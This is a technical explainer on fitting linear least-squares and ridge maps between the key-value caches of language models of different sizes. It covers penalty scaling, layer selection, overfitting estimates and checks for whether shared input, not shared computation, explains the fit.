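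In the regression, the first tokens of each sequence form a tight cluster that holds almost no information about the text. If every fourth token is sampled, starting with the first, this cluster makes up 500 of the 128,000 rows. If it lies five times as far from the average as a typical token, it would account for about 9% of the variance. The map could predict that part from any input that separates first tokens from the rest, so R² would rise slightly even if the two models shared no features of the text.

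Errors on the first token can also have a larger effect than errors on other tokens. Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In such a head, an error in that token's mapped key changes the attention weights of every later token, but least squares gives its row the same weight as any other.

Heo and colleagues mention no special treatment for the first token in their recipe. A simple precaution would be to leave it out of the fit and have the target model compute its keys and values directly. The first token attends only to itself, so this computation takes one pass over that token alone and gives the exact result.

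## Fitting the map by least squares

Once the activations are paired, each target head poses two regression problems, one for its keys and one for its values. In the 14B-to-32B map, each source table has about 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns (eight layers of eight heads), and the target table has the same rows and 128 columns. Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the summed squared error

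$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - x_t W - b \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the rows for token $t$.

### The closed-form solution

The offset is the easy part. Whatever the matrix is, the best offset makes the errors average zero, because $b$ could absorb any constant error that remained. If $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average rows, this means

$$b = \bar{y} - \bar{x} W$$

Putting this back into the sum replaces every $x_t$ by $x_t - \bar{x}$ and every $y_t$ by $y_t - \bar{y}$. One can therefore centre both tables by subtracting their averages, fit the matrix alone, and work out the offset afterwards. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred tables. The quantity left to minimise is $\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2$, and its derivative with respect to $W$ is $-2X^\top(Y - XW)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

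$$X^\top X\, W = X^\top Y, \qquad W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The squared error is bowl-shaped in $W$, so this is the minimum. The condition $X^\top(Y - XW) = 0$ means that the errors are uncorrelated with every source coordinate, so no other linear map from the source would give a smaller squared error. The 128 target columns don't affect each other, so fitting a whole head is 128 separate regressions that share one inverse.

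### An example with four tokens

Suppose the source has two coordinates, the target has one, and the calibration text has four tokens. The last four columns of the table give the predictions and errors of OLS and ridge regression, which is introduced below.

| Source vector | Target | OLS prediction | OLS error | Ridge prediction | Ridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
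| (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both coordinates and the target already average zero, so centring changes nothing and the offset is zero. The two products are

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and OLS gives the weights (2, 1). Each error is 0.5 in size, so the squared errors add up to 1. They also have a pattern: the error is positive when the first coordinate is active and negative when the second is, whatever the sign of the coordinate. A matrix can't reproduce that, because flipping the sign of its input always flips the sign of its output.

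R² compares the squared error that the map leaves with the squared error of always predicting the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

The squared targets add up to 11, so R² is 1 − 1/11, or 0.909.

R² for OLS can't be negative on the text used to fit the map, because OLS fits that text at least as well as a matrix of zeros, which scores zero. On other text, R² has no lower limit. If the source vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) appear in a new text with targets of 0.5 and −0.5, the map still predicts 2 and −2. The squared errors sum to 4.5 and the squared targets sum to 0.5, so R² is −8, even though both predictions have the right sign.

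Heo and colleagues computed an R² of 0.79 for keys and 0.65 for values in the 14B-to-32B map, using the same calibration text they fitted it on. Any fit partly adapts to chance patterns in its own rows, so R² should be lower on fresh tokens. If the rows were independent, the standard OLS formulas would put it at about 0.76 for keys and 0.61 for values. This correction is small, though the dependence between neighbouring tokens makes it larger. *Cross-model KV mappers*, an independent refit by a developer who publishes as anonymousmaharaj, applies the same recipe to Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B and reports an R² of 0.760 for keys and 0.625 for values on held-out text.

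### Near-duplicate inputs and the ridge penalty

The OLS formula needs the inverse of $X^\top X$, which doesn't exist if one source coordinate is an exact combination of others. If one coordinate nearly copies another, the inverse can exist, but OLS may put a large weight on the tiny difference between them. For example, we can add a third source coordinate to the four-token example that almost equals the first, with values 1.01, −0.99, −0.01 and −0.01. OLS now fits all four tokens perfectly, with weights of −48, 1 and 50. The difference between the third and first coordinates matches the pattern in the errors of the two-coordinate fit, so OLS multiplies that difference by 50 to remove them. On a new token where the two coordinates differ by 0.1 instead of 0.01, this would move the prediction by 5.

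Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises $\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, and the solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

With a penalty of only 0.01, the weights in the three-coordinate example become 0.04, 0.995 and 1.96. The first and third still add up to 2, as the original weight did, and R² is 0.92. The penalty has such a large effect here because it acts on each direction of the source separately. If the squared values along a principal direction (one of the uncorrelated axes of the source data) add up to $s$, ridge multiplies the OLS weight in that direction by

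$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda}$$

The difference between the two near-copies has an $s$ of about 0.0002, so ridge removes 98% of its weight. Their sum has an $s$ of about 4 and is hardly affected.

A strong penalty also shrinks the weights on useful directions. In the two-coordinate example, both directions have an $s$ of 2. A penalty of 2 halves the weights to (1, 0.5), which raises the squared error from 1 to 3.5 and lowers R² to 0.682. The two coordinates are orthogonal, so ridge has no duplication to correct.

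The real map's inputs contain a lot of duplication. Each layer only adds an update to the hidden state, so the keys and values of nearby layers carry much of the same content. Heo and colleagues also picked the eight source layers because each one predicts the same target layer well, which makes overlap likely. Because of this duplication, they chose ridge with a penalty of 0.01 to keep the inverse numerically stable.

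### What the penalty did in Qwen3

The penalty turned out not to matter much, as long as it was small. Heo and colleagues refitted the 14B-to-32B map with five values of $\lambda$ and measured the 32B's accuracy on HellaSwag:

| λ | HellaSwag accuracy | Difference from λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain OLS) | 80.86 | +0.13 |
| 0.0001 | 80.88 | +0.15 |
| 0.01 | 80.73 | – |
| 0.1 | 79.75 | −0.98 |
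| 1 | 64.94 | −15.79 |

Plain OLS does as well as ridge here. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a gap of 0.13 points is about 13 answers. The 128,000 rows were enough to fit the map without a penalty, despite any duplication among the 8,192 inputs. The sweep covers only one pair and one benchmark, and the penalty may matter more for the Llama pair, which has 20 source layers and 20,480 inputs.

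With a single source layer, the ridge penalty hurts performance. Heo and colleagues tested a simplified map that used one source layer and did not treat the RoPE rotation separately, once with ridge and once without. Removing ridge raised HellaSwag from 44.81 to 62.26, MMLU from 26.07 to 51.26 and ARC-Challenge from 27.65 to 36.43. GSM8K stayed close to zero either way. WinoGrande fell from 51.78 to 51.22, but both scores are close to chance.

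### A penalty on a sum or on an average

These results, including the 17-point difference on HellaSwag, are hard to reconcile with the formula as Heo and colleagues print it. In that formula, $X^\top X$ is a plain sum over all the tokens, which makes a penalty of 0.01 negligible. Ridge and OLS should then give practically the same map, whether there is one source layer or eight.

The drop at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't fit the plain sum either. Under that sum, the penalty would halve directions with a variance of about 0.000008, or a standard deviation of 0.003. Heo and colleagues ran the models in a 16-bit format that rounds numbers between 1 and 2 by up to 0.004. If the source's keys and values are roughly of that size, these directions hold little more than rounding error, and shrinking them shouldn't cause a 16-point drop.

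Both results make more sense if the code divides $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ by the number of tokens, so that $\lambda$ is added to an average. A penalty of 0.01 then halves the weight on directions with a variance of 0.01, which could well hold real content. The division would also explain why the penalty does less harm with eight source layers than with one. If eight layers hold copies of the same content, each with a variance of 0.01, their variances add up to 0.08 along the shared direction, and ridge keeps 0.08/(0.08 + 0.01), or 89%, of the weight instead of half. Heo and colleagues mention no such division, so this is an inference. If it is right, the choice of coordinates in the source does affect their maps, and the estimate that this effect is negligible is wrong because it assumes a plain sum.

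Qu and colleagues give the same formula and also set the penalty to 0.01, but their $\lambda$ may not mean the same thing. Their own map, which uses one head per source layer, kept between 96.6% and 104.0% of the 32B's HellaSwag accuracy for penalties from 0 to 100. If the formula used an average, a penalty of 100 should have shrunk most weights to almost nothing, so they probably used the plain sum. They also list six results for the original map, but these can't settle the question, because four of them equal the accuracies of Heo and colleagues divided by 82.65, the 32B's own score, and so aren't independent evidence.

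One can avoid the problem by setting the penalty relative to the data. With $p$ source coordinates, the average of the diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ is its trace divided by $p$, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda = \alpha\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(X^\top X)}{p}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ means the same thing whether $X^\top X$ is a sum or an average, and however large the activations are. Activation size varies widely between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed a similar average for the hidden states of several models, using the variance within groups of texts that share a label. It was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A fixed penalty of 1 would dominate the fit in the first model and have almost no effect in the second.

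Scaling each source coordinate to unit variance before the fit has a similar effect. *Social-JEPA* (2026), which aligns networks outside language modelling, recommends both scaling and centring. Scaling doesn't remove near-copies, though, because two coordinates can have unit variance and still be almost identical.

### Size and cost of the map

The full 14B-to-32B map has a weight for every combination of input and output in each of its regressions:

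$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{keys, values}} \times \underbrace{64}_{\text{layers}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{heads}} \times \underbrace{(8 \times 8 \times 128)}_{\text{inputs}} \times \underbrace{128}_{\text{outputs}} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

The offsets add only 131,072 numbers. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 4.3 gigabytes. The map is as large as a small language model, but only about a thirtieth the size of the 32B. Its size doesn't depend on how long the text is.

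Heo and colleagues fitted this map in about 52 minutes on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. For the keys of one target layer, forming $X^\top X$ takes 128,000 × 8,192², or about 8.6 trillion, multiplications. Forming $X^\top Y$ for all eight heads takes about 1.1 trillion, and solving the equations takes less than that. The eight heads share the same inputs, so each layer needs only one $X^\top X$ for the keys and one for the values.

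Heo and colleagues say that forming $X^\top X$ takes most of the fitting time, but their timings cast some doubt on this. The Llama map has 2.5 times as many inputs and 80 target layers, so this step needs almost eight times as many multiplications, yet the whole fit took about 50 minutes. The smallest of the six maps took the longest to fit, at 87 minutes. Other steps, such as running the models or comparing source layers, must account for a good part of the total.

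Fitting a map between smaller models requires less powerful hardware. anonymousmaharaj fitted the map from Qwen3 0.6B to 1.7B on two RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards. Each map works in only one direction, so passing work back and forth between two models requires two maps.

### Other ways to fit a linear map

On the tokens used for the fit, OLS gives the highest R² a linear map can reach. Other methods fit those tokens less well, either because they are meant to do better on new text or because they optimize something other than squared error.

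| Method | What it assumes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | One matrix relates the two models on all text | There are many more tokens than inputs |
| Ridge | Very large weights are mostly noise | Inputs overlap heavily, or text is short |
| Orthogonal (Procrustes) map | Distances and angles are the same in both models | Data is scarce, or the question is whether the models differ only by a rotation |
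| Regression on principal components | The source's high-variance directions hold what the target needs | There are fewer tokens than inputs |
| Gradient training | A measure of success that responds smoothly to changes in the weights | The goal is not squared error, or the map is not linear |

An orthogonal map may rotate and reflect the source's vectors but not stretch them. The task of finding the best one is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it too has a closed-form solution. As *Rotate2Think* (2026) sets out, Schönemann showed in 1966 that one computes the singular value decomposition of the product of the two centred tables and leaves out the stretching factors:

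$$X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

In the four-token example, this gives the weights (0.89, 0.45), which point in the same direction as the OLS weights but have a length of 1. R² is only 0.63. Multiplying both weights by 2.24 would restore the OLS solution, but a single scale factor is enough only because the two source coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

For a pair of 128-dimensional heads, an orthogonal matrix has 8,128 free parameters, about half as many as an unrestricted one, so it is harder to overfit. But training determines a value head's coordinates only up to an invertible matrix, and an orthogonal map can undo only rotations and reflections. Orthogonal maps also work poorly with eight source layers. The usual version requires source and target vectors to have the same dimension, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points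 out. Another version allows different dimensions, but with the 8,192 inputs from eight layers, it would have to select 128 perpendicular directions without rescaling any of them.

Rotations have done well at mapping objects other than keys and values. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues, who aligned the later layers of image networks trained from different random starts and found that an orthogonal map did as well as a general linear one. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared language models from different families. For each word, they estimated the direction in the hidden state that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps between models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. A rotation kept 92% of the steering effect that a ridge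 map achieved. This is strong evidence that word directions in hidden states have similar geometry in different models, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for keys and values.

*StateBridge* (2026), a method for passing hidden states between language models, argues for rotations because they preserve the inner products between the source's token vectors, whereas ridge can distort them even when its error on each token is small. This is a good reason if the aim is to keep the source's geometry, but it matters less for a KV cache, because the target's attention depends on inner products between its own queries and the mapped keys. If the target stretches a direction that the source does not, an accurate map has to stretch it too, which a rotation cannot do.

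Regression on principal components suits cases with more inputs than observations, where OLS has no unique solution. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, had this problem when they mapped hidden states between model sizes in three families, because they fitted on only 1,024 prompts and took one vector from each, at the last token. They reduced each model's vectors to their highest-variance directions, fitted a ridge regression between the two reduced sets, and expanded the result to the target's full hidden state. For row vectors, the map is $W = P_S B P_T^\top$, where the columns of $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the directions kept in the source and target, and $B$ is the matrix fitted by the ridge regression.

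Bonás and colleagues chose the number of directions and a relative penalty by the error on 512 further prompts. All three pairs ended up with 256 directions, the most they had allowed, so a larger number might have done better. The method discards everything outside the chosen directions, however useful. The vector they wanted to transfer, a direction associated with unsafe tool calls, had only 24% to 59% of its squared length inside the part of the source that they kept. Ridge avoids this sharp cut by shrinking weak directions gradually.

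The four-token example shows the risk. Its two source coordinates have the same variance, so variance gives no reason to keep one over the other, but keeping only the first gives an R² of 0.73, while keeping only the second gives 0.18.

Gradient training adjusts the map's weights in many small steps. For a linear map and squared error, it approaches the closed-form solution more slowly than direct calculation, so there is no reason to use it when the closed form is feasible to compute. It becomes useful when the objective has no closed form. For example, Chen and colleagues trained the maps in both directions between two models together, so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker follow their transfer rules but fitted a separate ridge map in each direction between each pair of models. Nonlinear maps also generally need gradient training.

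The value map can also be fitted to minimise the error in the target's head outputs instead of the error in the values. This objective is better and still has a closed-form solution, because fixing the keys fixes the attention weights, and the head's output is then a linear function of the value map. Qu and colleagues used it to correct their value maps with a second least-squares fit, on 24 long documents with four questions each. They kept the correction small so that the map would still fit the original calibration text. The same approach doesn't work for keys, because they affect the output through the softmax, which is not linear.

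## Choosing which source layers and heads to map from

Before using any of these fitting methods, a researcher must choose which source layers feed each target layer, because the 14B has 40 layers and the 32B has 64. Heo and colleagues made this choice using the calibration data. They regressed every target layer on every source layer, one head at a time, and averaged R² over the target layer's eight heads. This gives one 40-by-64 grid for the keys and another for the values.

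The high values lie along the diagonal, so source layers best predict target layers at a similar relative depth. The best cell for keys reaches 0.81. For Qwen3 8B and 32B, which differ more in size, the best cell is 0.65 and the diagonal is more blurred.

The best cell belongs to the most predictable target layer, so it overstates how well a single source layer usually predicts a target layer. When each target layer uses its own best source layer, the average R² is only 0.56 for keys and 0.32 for values.

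The grid pairs heads by number, so a source layer could score badly just because its useful heads are numbered differently. Fitting each target head from all eight heads of the source layer would avoid this, but would give each regression eight times as many inputs. The averages of 0.56 and 0.32 probably come from a joint fit like this, since the one-layer version of the final map, which uses all eight heads, has the same R².

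### Keeping the best k layers

For the final map, Heo and colleagues rank the source layers for each target layer by their R² in the grid, averaged over keys and values, and keep the best $k$. They join all the heads of these layers into one input and refit each target head on it by ridge regression. Keys and values use the same source layers, but the map predicts keys only from keys and values only from values.

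The table shows how R² grows with $k$ for the 14B-to-32B map. These values were measured on the calibration text, so the last two columns estimate R² on new text.

| Source layers | Inputs per regression | R², keys | R², values | Keys, new text (estimate) | Values, new text (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 40 (all) | 40,960 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

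For ordinary least squares with $n$ independent rows and $p$ inputs, the squared error on new rows is about $n^2/(n-p)^2$ times the error on the fitted rows. With 128,000 rows, that factor is 1.14 for eight layers and 2.16 for all 40. The apparent gain from 0.79 to 0.85 could therefore be entirely overfitting, and the 40-layer map could predict new text worse than the eight-layer one. The ridge penalty would reduce this effect, while the dependence between neighbouring tokens would increase it. On HellaSwag, the 32B's accuracy at $k = 8$ was within 0.3 points of its best value at any $k$, so the other 32 layers add little that the model can use. Using all 40 would also make the map five times as large, with 5.4 billion weights.

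Ranking source layers separately can select several that hold the same content. Suppose two layers each explain the same half of a target's variance, and a third explains a different 40%. The top two together explain only 50%, while the first and third would explain 90%. Greedy selection avoids this by adding the layer that raises the joint R² most at each step.

Heo and colleagues tried greedy selection on nine target layers. Six source layers gave 92% of the all-layer R² for keys and 88% for values. The final map uses eight separately ranked layers, which give 94% for keys and 86% for values. The comparison is rough because the greedy figures are averages over three kinds of text, but greedy selection might need a couple fewer layers. They kept the separate ranking because it takes less computation.

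### What one layer costs the target model

The 32B model barely works with a single source layer. In the version of the map that leaves the RoPE rotation in the keys, using one source layer instead of eight lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 80.73 to 44.81, MMLU from 77.70 to 26.07 and GSM8K from 90.98 to 0.38. Random guessing would score 25 on HellaSwag and MMLU.

Part of this loss comes from the ridge penalty. Without it, HellaSwag accuracy is 80.86 with eight layers and 62.26 with one, so reducing the number of layers on its own lowers accuracy by 18.6 points.

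Performance drops much less on ordinary text. Heo and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The 32B model's perplexity is 6.79 with its own cache, 7.35 with an eight-layer map and 9.86 with an unpenalised one-layer map. With that one-layer map, the model can still continue an article reasonably well, but it solves only 1.44% of the GSM8K problems.

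### Selecting k on the reported benchmarks

Heo and colleagues tried eleven values of $k$ for each pair of models and kept the one with the best average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU. They meant to include WinoGrande in the average, but had not run it at most values of $k$. They chose 8 layers for Qwen3 14B to 32B, 12 for Qwen3 8B to 32B, and 20 for the Llama pair.

They chose $k$ on the same three benchmarks they report results on, which could inflate the reported accuracy. To measure this, they left out one benchmark at a time, chose $k$ again from the other two, and compared accuracy on the omitted benchmark at the old and new $k$. Across six pairs, $k$ stayed the same in 12 of the 18 cases. Accuracy on the omitted benchmark fell by 0.30 points on average and by at most 2.49. It could not have risen, because the new $k$ does at least as well as the old one on the other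 two benchmarks, so if it also did better on the omitted one, they would have chosen it originally.

For the 14B-to-32B map, the loss was at most 0.61 points even though the chosen $k$ changed to 4, 6 or 10. Accuracy must therefore vary little with $k$ in that range.

This check probably understates the problem a little. All three benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it gives to fixed answers, so a $k$ that suits two of them is likely to suit the third. PIQA, BoolQ and ARC-Easy provide a stronger check because they played no part in choosing $k$. On these, the 32B kept an average of 99.9% of its usual accuracy with the 14B's mapped cache, so the good result for this pair doesn't depend on how $k$ was chosen.

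### Why pooling heads works

Pooling helps because different heads hold partly overlapping information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* measures this overlap within single models. The researchers ran 150 short web texts, about 30,000 tokens, through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted least-squares maps from each head to others in the same layer or later ones. For each target head, they then ranked the possible source heads by R² and refitted the map using the best few together.

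With three input heads, the mean R² for keys was 0.71, close to the 0.76 with five. The paper's figures for single heads are less consistent, with a median R² of 0.57 in one place, about 0.50 in another, and means below 0.30 in an appendix. By any of these figures, one head usually holds only part of what another stores, and adding more heads supplies some of the rest.

This overlap comes from training. In a Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, the average R² for a single input head was below 0.05, and fewer than 5% of pairs exceeded 0.10.

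A short calculation shows why random heads predict each other so badly. Let the hidden state $x$ have $m$ independent entries of equal variance, and let $A$ and $B$ be random key matrices of $m$ by $d$ numbers. The keys $xA$ contain only the part of $x$ in the $d$ directions that $A$ reads. A random direction has on average $d/m$ of its squared length in that space, so the best linear map from $xA$ to $xB$ has

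$$R^2 \approx \frac{d}{m} = \frac{128}{4096} \approx 0.03$$

for Llama 3.1 8B. Five random heads together would reach only about 0.16.

The paper proves a weaker but more certain result. With probability close to one, the squared error of the best map is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}d(m-d)$. The total variance is about $md$, so this rules out an R² above roughly 0.52. (The paper also states the bound as $\tfrac{1}{2}md$, but the proof doesn't support that.)

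The assumption of equal variance doesn't fit trained models, whose hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. So two heads that read different directions can still predict each other if those directions are correlated in the text. Training changes both the hidden states and the key matrices, so we can't tell from the comparison with random weights how much each contributes.

The researchers tracked how the matrices changed during training in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. They counted the directions that a layer's heads share by adding up the ranks of the separate matrices and subtracting the rank of the matrices joined together. For example, if two heads each read 128 directions and together read 228 distinct directions, they share 28.

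After 100 training steps, the heads of a layer shared fewer than five directions for queries, keys or values. The overlap then grew fastest for keys, more slowly for queries and hardly at all for values. At first, each head's best predictor was almost always in another layer, but by 50,000 to 100,000 steps it was more often in the same layer. The early pattern means little, because all the fits were close to zero at that point and most of a model's heads are in other layers.

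### Keys overlap more than values

The same paper tests how useful this overlap is by rebuilding half of a model's heads from the others, using at most five inputs for each. The table gives the accuracy of an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell is for rebuilt keys and the second for rebuilt values.

| Tests | Full cache | Fitted on maths | Fitted on code | Fitted on psychology |
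|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (six tests) | 36.77 | 34.80 / 32.47 | 34.86 / 30.46 | 33.79 / 31.53 |
| Code | 58.35 | 51.82 / 42.68 | 45.73 / 49.39 | 46.34 / 35.36 |
| Computing, law, health, psychology | 41.68 | 40.60 / 37.25 | 40.52 / 35.91 | 40.00 / 41.16 |

The paper concludes that rebuilding keys does less harm, which holds in seven of the nine cases. In the two exceptions, the fitting text resembles the test. One uses code for both, and the other fits on psychology and tests on a set of subjects that includes it. The code exception is weak evidence because that test has only 164 problems and the gap is six. Still, the more reliable finding seems to be that maps between keys transfer better to other kinds of text.

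The same difference appears between models. For keys, the 14B-to-32B map with one source layer reaches 70% of the R² it reaches with eight, but for values it reaches only 50%. Value heads have less in common with each other than key heads do, so the map has to draw on more source layers to predict them.

The number of input heads may matter more than whether they come from the same model. When the researchers rebuilt half of Qwen3 32B's cache from its own remaining heads, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 82.70 to 77.02. When Heo and colleagues replaced the whole cache with one mapped from the 14B model, accuracy fell only from 82.65 to 80.70. Their map used 64 input heads for each target head, compared with at most five in the first experiment. The two experiments also used different calibration data, so this isn't a clean comparison.

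### A good fit does not identify a counterpart

Researchers comparing two models can't conclude from a high R² that head 5 in layer 20 of one corresponds to head 2 in layer 32 of the other, because many other source heads would also fit.

If a target head were a copy of one source head with its coordinates rotated, every other source head would predict the target exactly as well as it predicts the copied head. If the median R² between heads in the source is about 0.5, as in Llama 3.1 8B, half of those other heads would reach at least 0.5 on the target with no special relation to it.

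To argue that a target head has a counterpart in the source model, a researcher would need to show that one source head fits clearly better than the runner-up, and that R² drops when that head is left out of the pool. The weights of the pooled map are a poor substitute for these tests because ridge spreads weight among inputs that hold the same content, so the head with the largest weights may not be the one that does the same job.

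### Pairing layers by depth

Most studies that map hidden states avoid the search by pairing layers at the same relative depth. They map to target layer $l_T$ from source layer $l_S \approx l_T L_S / L_T$, where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the numbers of layers in the source and target models. For example, layer 32 of Qwen3 32B would be mapped from layer 20 of Qwen3 14B. Bello and colleagues chose their layers this way, and suggest mapping from all source layers to one target layer as an alternative. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) also takes hidden states at the same relative depth in each model.

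The diagonal in the R² grid suggests that this rule picks reasonable layers for keys and values too. Heo and colleagues don't compare their selection with, say, the eight source layers nearest the same relative depth. That comparison would show whether the grid is worth computing.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the pairing instead. They worked with hidden states at the last token of a prompt, not with heads. If $X$ holds one row for each source layer, their method predicts all the target layers at once as

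$$\hat{Y} = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z), \qquad Z = \alpha(X)\, X\, W$$

The matrix $\alpha(X)$ has one row per target layer. The weights in each row are positive, add up to one, and set how much each source layer contributes. A small attention mechanism computes these weights separately for each prompt. The matrix $W$ converts the weighted mixture of source layers to the target's coordinates, and FF is a small feed-forward network. $W$ and FF are the same for every layer. The researchers trained the attention mechanism, $W$ and FF by gradient descent on 1,030 conversations.

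One study tested learned weights over source layers on 42 ordered pairs from seven models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One measure was how often the mapped state was closer to the correct target state than to the state for any other prompt. For maps from smaller to larger models, this was 81% with learned weights, compared with 69% when the layers were fixed by relative depth and the rest was trained in the same way. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers.

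This supports pooling for hidden states as well, but all layers share a single $W$, so the layer weights may have to make up for differences between layers that a separate matrix for each target layer could handle. The 12-point advantage may therefore be smaller for maps like those of Heo and colleagues, which have separate matrices. Relative depth was also the second-best method overall, and its disadvantage was smallest within model families, the case that matters here.

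### Matching heads by what they attend to

A head's attention pattern, the table of weights $a_{tj}$ that each token gives to earlier tokens, has the same shape in every model that reads the same text. It also stays the same under any change of a head's coordinates that leaves the model's output alone. Researchers can therefore compare patterns across models directly, without fitting a map first. They have done so in three systems meant to save computation:

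- Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STS*, list the tokens that each head attends to most, over 100 sample texts. They pair each head of the larger model with the smaller model's head whose list overlaps most with its own. One small-model head can serve several large-model heads.
- Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, pair each attention pattern in Qwen2 72B with the most similar one anywhere in Qwen2 0.5B or 7B, measured by cosine similarity. They choose the pairs anew for each prompt.
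- Jin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, build each target pattern as a weighted average of all the patterns in one source layer. They pair layers by counting back from the last one. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and the 1.7B has 28, so layer 1 of the 1.7B gets layer 9 of the 8B.

The last two studies found that the earliest layers match badly. Zhao and colleagues replaced the attention patterns in the 72B model eight layers at a time and measured MMLU accuracy. Accuracy was between 54% and 57% for the first two groups of layers, and between 68% and 83% for the other eight. Jin and colleagues computed a grid of fits between all layers of the 8B and 1.7B models, much like the R² grid, and decided to let the target model compute its first one to three layers itself.

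Jin and colleagues transfer patterns because they believe that keys and values need complex nonlinear translation between models. Heo and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general rule, since a linear map kept 73% to 98% of the target's accuracy on four of their six model pairs.

Attention patterns would be an awkward way to choose inputs for such a map. Each query head has its own pattern, but in Qwen3 32B eight query heads share one set of keys and values, so their patterns could best match those of eight different source heads. Patterns also don't show what the values contain.

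Similar attention patterns are not enough to establish which heads are counterparts. Two heads with an attention sink on the first token can have similar patterns even when they behave differently on the rest of the text. A researcher could leave out the first token and check whether the best match is still clearly better than the others.

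## Checking that the fit reflects more than shared input

The 14B and 32B models read the same tokens, so a map between their heads would have some predictive accuracy even if the two models had no computation in common. Part of a key or value can depend only on which token is present, and both models receive that information at the start.

Suppose that 80% of the variance in a target head's values depends only on the token, and the other 20% on the context. The source also encodes the token, in a form that a matrix can convert to the target's, but its contextual information is unrelated to the target's. The map then predicts only the token part, which it does perfectly, so R² is 0.8 even though the models share no contextual feature.

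Pooling source heads can also raise R² without any shared context. If a source head mixes token and context in the same directions, with the same 80:20 split, its contextual part acts as noise and R² is only 0.64. With eight such heads whose contextual parts are unrelated, most of the noise averages out and R² rises to 0.78. So even though the real map's R² rises when it uses eight source layers instead of one, this doesn't by itself show that the extra layers supply contextual features.

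In the first layer, shared input accounts for the whole fit. The hidden state there is the vector the model learned for each token, so a token's values and un-rotated keys are the same wherever it occurs. Later layers add context, but the token's own contribution can persist.

Six checks help to separate shared input from shared computation. The last column shows which ones Heo and colleagues report.

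| Check | What it rules out | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| R² on held-out passages | Overfitting | Partly, on HellaSwag text |
| Shuffled pairing | A fit that comes from the number of inputs | No |
| Baseline from token and position | Shared input | No |
| Untrained source or target | Similarity that needs no training | No |
| Unrelated layers | Content that every layer holds | Yes, in the R² grid |
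| R² for each direction | A few large directions that dominate the average | No |

For the four checks marked "no", there seem to be no published results on maps between the heads of two models.

### Held-out passages

Heo and colleagues list R² values by number of source layers, computed on the calibration text itself. A better design splits the documents before any fitting into one group for fitting the map, one for choosing the number of layers and the penalty, and one for computing the final R².

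The data has to be split by document because a map with 8,192 inputs can memorise the average activations of 500 passages, which would improve its fit on other tokens from those passages.

Heo and colleagues also computed R² on text from HellaSwag, which they had not used for the fit. The 14B-to-32B map scored 0.75 for keys and 0.56 for values, compared with 0.79 and 0.65 on the calibration text. Most of this map's R² carried over to a different kind of text, so overfitting explains little of it. The check is still worth running, because R² for keys on HellaSwag was negative for all three model pairs from Mistral's Ministral 3 family.

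Held-out text does nothing about shared input, since both models read the same tokens there too.

### Shuffled pairing

The researcher checks this by pairing each source passage with the wrong target passage and refitting the map. R² on the fitting text will stay above zero because, with $n$ independent rows and $p$ inputs, even unrelated data give an R² of about $p/n$, which is 0.06 for eight source layers and 0.32 for all 40. On new text, the same maps would have R² values of about −0.07 and −0.47.

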